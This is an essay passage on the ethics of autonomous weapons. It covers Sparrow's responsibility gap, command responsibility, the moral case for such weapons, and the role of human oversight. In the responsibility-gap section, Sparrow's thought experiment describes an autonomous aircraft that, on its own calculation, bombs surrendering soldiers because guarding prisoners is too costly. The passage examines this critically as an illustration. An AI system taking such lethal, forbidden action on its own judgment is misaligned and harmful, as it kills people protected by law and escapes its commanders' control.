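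Jenkins and Purves, in a reply to Sparrow also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), deny that there is a moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons for the convention to reflect. They call the distinction "illusory".

Conventions also change. If revulsion at autonomous weapons faded as they became familiar, armies could make their use respectful just by using them often enough. Sparrow could answer that a treaty would prevent this. He notes that many people once thought chemical weapons legitimate, and that states prohibited them only after a long argument. This gives states a reason to act quickly if the convention is worth keeping, but Sparrow's argument doesn't show that it is.

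### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps learning during use, its maker and user may be unable to predict or control it, so it seems unfair to blame them for the result.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applied the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources; it has not malfunctioned or received a confused order. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

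Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects them all. The programmers built a system that forms its own aims and learns from experience, so they could not foresee this decision. The commander ordered the mission but did not order the massacre, and could not foresee it either. The aircraft made the decision, but it is hard to see how anyone could hold it responsible, since punishment would mean nothing to a machine. In general, blaming the people behind a machine becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.

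This matters to Sparrow because he thinks a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, the families of dead soldiers are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame because he thinks using it treats the enemy like vermin.

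The aircraft in Sparrow's example has beliefs and aims, unlike a Harpy searching for radars. He later acknowledged that his argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, and that some weapons in development would probably have no agency. Real weapons may still raise a milder form of the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that nobody can reliably predict how trained systems will behave in conditions unlike those they were trained in.

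### Commanders, engineers and signatures

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders are already liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known it was planned and did nothing to prevent it, or if they failed to punish it afterwards. Heyns doubted that the doctrine would transfer easily to machines, because commanders may not understand the software well enough to know what it will do.

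Leveringhaus thinks this excuses them too easily. A commander who can't predict a particular attack may still know that the weapon sometimes behaves unexpectedly, and choosing to use it anyway can be reckless. Suppose tests show that a munition attacks surrendering soldiers in one of every 200 cases, and the commander sends a large number of them into a battle where 400 groups are likely to surrender. The commander should expect about two unlawful attacks, and can fairly be held responsible for taking that risk even though nobody could predict which groups would die.

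A responsibility gap would remain for failures that no reasonable test could have revealed, but ordinary equipment has such failures too. If a munition fails unexpectedly because nobody tested it properly, someone is responsible for the inadequate testing, so there is no gap.

Responsibility can also extend beyond the commander. The military already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute, wants to apply that distinction to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a system. An engineer who followed good procedures would bear less responsibility than one who ignored a known fault. The proposal is sensible, though it requires records of what each person knew.

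The philosopher Erich Riesen regards sharing blame as an advantage. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, he compares a commander who decides alone on a drone strike with a panel of eleven people who vote on it. If the strike turns out to be wrong, he thinks it is better for eleven people to share the guilt, because the harm of being guilty grows faster than the guilt itself. For example, if the harm grew with the square of the guilt, one person with 11 units of guilt would suffer 121 units of harm, while eleven people with one unit each would suffer 11 in total.

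This calculation counts only the burden on the guilty, not the incentive to be careful. Riesen accepts that drone pilots might take less care if they felt less responsible, but says that an autonomous weapon's behaviour would not change. He is right about the weapon, but the engineers who decide whether to run another test may be less careful if each expects a hundredth of the blame.

Another solution is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. Heyns suggested making this a condition of using such weapons, along with recording devices and a compulsory review of the footage after every lethal attack. An officer who has to accept responsibility in writing before a launch has a strong reason to ask for the weapon's test results first.

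But a signature can't make someone guilty, because blame depends on what the person knew and could have done. An officer who signs without access to the test results, or without the power to refuse, has accepted a punishment that he or she may not deserve. A person can still promise to pay for any damage, as a state can. The United States, for example, compensated the victims of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and shot civilians.

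### An overseer to blame

Sparrow thought that having a person approve each attack would close the responsibility gap only for a while, because the pressures that lead armies to want autonomous weapons, such as the speed of battle, also lead them to remove the operator. He did not discuss operators who stay but can do very little.

Suppose an officer has 20 seconds to approve a strike, the file contains nothing to suggest a mistake, and the bomb kills a farmer. Investigators can name the officer who approved the strike, but Sparrow required someone who could *justly* be held responsible, and this officer had no way to discover the error. The officer also fails the tracing condition unless he or she understands what the software can do. The person to blame may be the commander who set the pace, or the official who knew that the software made such mistakes and approved it anyway. If so, there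 was never a responsibility gap, and having the officer approve strikes mainly draws blame away from people who deserve it.

An overseer closes the responsibility gap only if they have enough time, information and authority to stop the attack. If the army can't provide these, investigators should look first at whoever designed the procedure.

### The moral case for autonomous weapons

The case for autonomous weapons begins with the fact that soldiers sometimes kill because they are terrified or have just seen a friend die. Soldiers have also tortured prisoners and raped civilians. Heyns, who did not support these weapons, acknowledged that machines would typically not act out of revenge, panic or spite, and would not torture anyone unless someone programmed them to.

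A robot does not need to protect itself, so if it could not determine whether a figure in a doorway was hostile, it could move closer and fire only if the figure fired first. Arkin adds that robots may have better sensors than humans and combine information faster.

An army also has duties to its own soldiers. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that in a just war, a state should not expose them to unnecessary lethal risk, so it should send a drone if the drone can do the job as well as a crewed aircraft. Riesen extends the principle to psychological and moral harm. Drone pilots in Nevada are safe from enemy fire, but they can still suffer from trauma and guilt. On this argument, an autonomous weapon would only have to obey the law of war as well as a human-controlled one. But Strawser thought the objections to autonomous weapons outweighed his principle.

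Some designs might avoid killing. Riesen mentions John Canning's idea of a "dream machine" that would attack weapons instead of the people holding them. If it worked, a herder it mistook for a fighter would lose a rifle but survive.

The strongest form of the case is that armies may have a duty to use autonomous weapons if these comply with the law better than people do. Heyns reported this argument, which compares the duty to one that some human rights groups have proposed, that armies with precision bombs should use them. Suppose an infantry assault on a village would probably kill 12 civilians and six of the army's own soldiers, while autonomous munitions would achieve the same result and kill four civilians and no soldiers. A commander who chose the infantry so that a human would decide each death would be accepting 14 more deaths. Jenkins and Purves argue that using autonomous weapons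 in such a case is consistent with respect for people.

Sparrow replies that the right standard for avoiding deliberate or negligent attacks on civilians is perfection. Nobody could excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. He also gives little weight to claims that civilians would prefer autonomous weapons, because people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either.

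Sparrow is right that a better average does not excuse wrongdoing. But a commander who has to take the village can't choose a method that avoids all deaths, and it is hard to see why the villagers should face the more dangerous method. His reply is more persuasive when the army could leave the village alone.

### Whether the machines would be better

The duty to use autonomous weapons depends on their performing better than people, and nobody has shown that they do. Sparrow opposes these weapons but thinks they might outperform people against submarines, aircraft and tanks within a limited area. Identifying legitimate targets is much harder in towns, where a man may carry a rifle as a matter of honour, children climb on old tanks in playgrounds, and a badly wounded soldier can look like one lying in ambush.

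A British commission concluded in 2014 that nobody could program autonomous weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions in ground combat. Its chair has since returned to the question in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* because AI has improved so much. Language models can now state the law far more accurately than any system could then. But no armed force has published a comparison of the mistakes that soldiers and autonomous weapons make in the same kind of attack, so the figures for the village remain hypothetical.

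Comparing autonomous weapons with frightened infantry also overstates their advantage. A drone operator far from the battle has no reason to fear for his or her life, and software that recognised civilians well could warn that operator. The case for *autonomous* weapons therefore needs a benefit from removing the person from the decision, not just from danger. One such benefit is the reduction in trauma and guilt that Riesen describes. Sparrow describes others for submarines that can't use radio without revealing their position, battles where the enemy jams the links, and air combat that lasts seconds. Few civilians are usually near air and undersea combat, so the hope of preventing atrocities is a weak reason for autonomy there.

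Because autonomous weapons have no anger or reluctance, they could prevent crimes committed in rage but also make it easier for governments to commit crimes as a matter of policy. A government that orders a massacre today needs many soldiers to obey, and some may refuse. Heyns noted that robots don't question their commanders or stage coups, and feared that governments would use them against their own people.

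Mistakes by autonomous weapons could also cause more harm. Leveringhaus points out that an armed system can do far more damage than a single soldier, and munitions that run the same software would share its faults.

### Cheaper force and more wars

Even if autonomous weapons made each war less deadly, they might make wars more common. Heyns argued that people's fear of dying or losing loved ones helps keep governments from going to war. If machines do the fighting, voters may lose interest and leaders may use force more readily. If the weapons halved the civilian deaths in each war but made wars three times as common, total civilian deaths would rise by 50%.

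Riesen answers that the same objection applies to any technology that makes war safer for one's own side, and that those who raise it need evidence that autonomous weapons are different. Leveringhaus adds that such evidence is hard to find, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to see whether the superpowers would have fought. Having more wars would also not be worse in every respect if some of them stopped massacres. Sparrow accepts that the objection applies to remotely piloted weapons too.

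Heyns distinguished reducing soldiers' risk from removing it altogether, which he thought turned war into one-sided killing. But remotely piloted drones have already removed most of the risk to their crews. Autonomy adds scale and secrecy. Satellite links limit how many drones an army can fly at once, and autonomous weapons would loosen that limit. Leveringhaus expects them to suit small covert attacks, because a weapon that sends no signals is harder to detect. A government that could strike a laboratory abroad without risking a pilot or telling the public might do so more often. This is plausible but unproven, and more plausible for raids than for full-scale wars.

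The safety might not last either. Heyns warned that an enemy who can't reach soldiers may attack civilians instead, and that other states and armed groups would eventually get the same weapons.

### What fairness and oversight could answer

Fairness resolves very little of this. Equal error rates would address the complaint that a machine had absorbed its makers' prejudices, but they would not help the conscript at the stream. If the dignity argument is right, a munition that treats every conscript alike still wrongs all of them.

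Human oversight could do more to address these objections, provided that an officer watched the conscript and had time to think. The officer would then have to decide whether the conscript should die, could choose to spare him, and could fairly be blamed for a mistake. This would answer most of the dignity argument, close most of the responsibility gap, and probably satisfy much of the public opinion on which Sparrow relies. Limits set before launch would make the commander answerable for the risk, but nobody could choose to spare the conscript during the attack.

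Such oversight would remove some of the advantages of autonomous weapons, since the officer needs time and a working radio link. A ship under missile attack could be lost with its crew as a result, while in the valley the army might lose a chance to kill one soldier.

Neither fairness nor human oversight addresses the fear of more wars. A fleet of remotely piloted drones with careful operators and equal error rates would still let a government fight without risking its own soldiers. Its parliament, courts and voters would have to restrain it, and they could do so only if they knew about the attacks.
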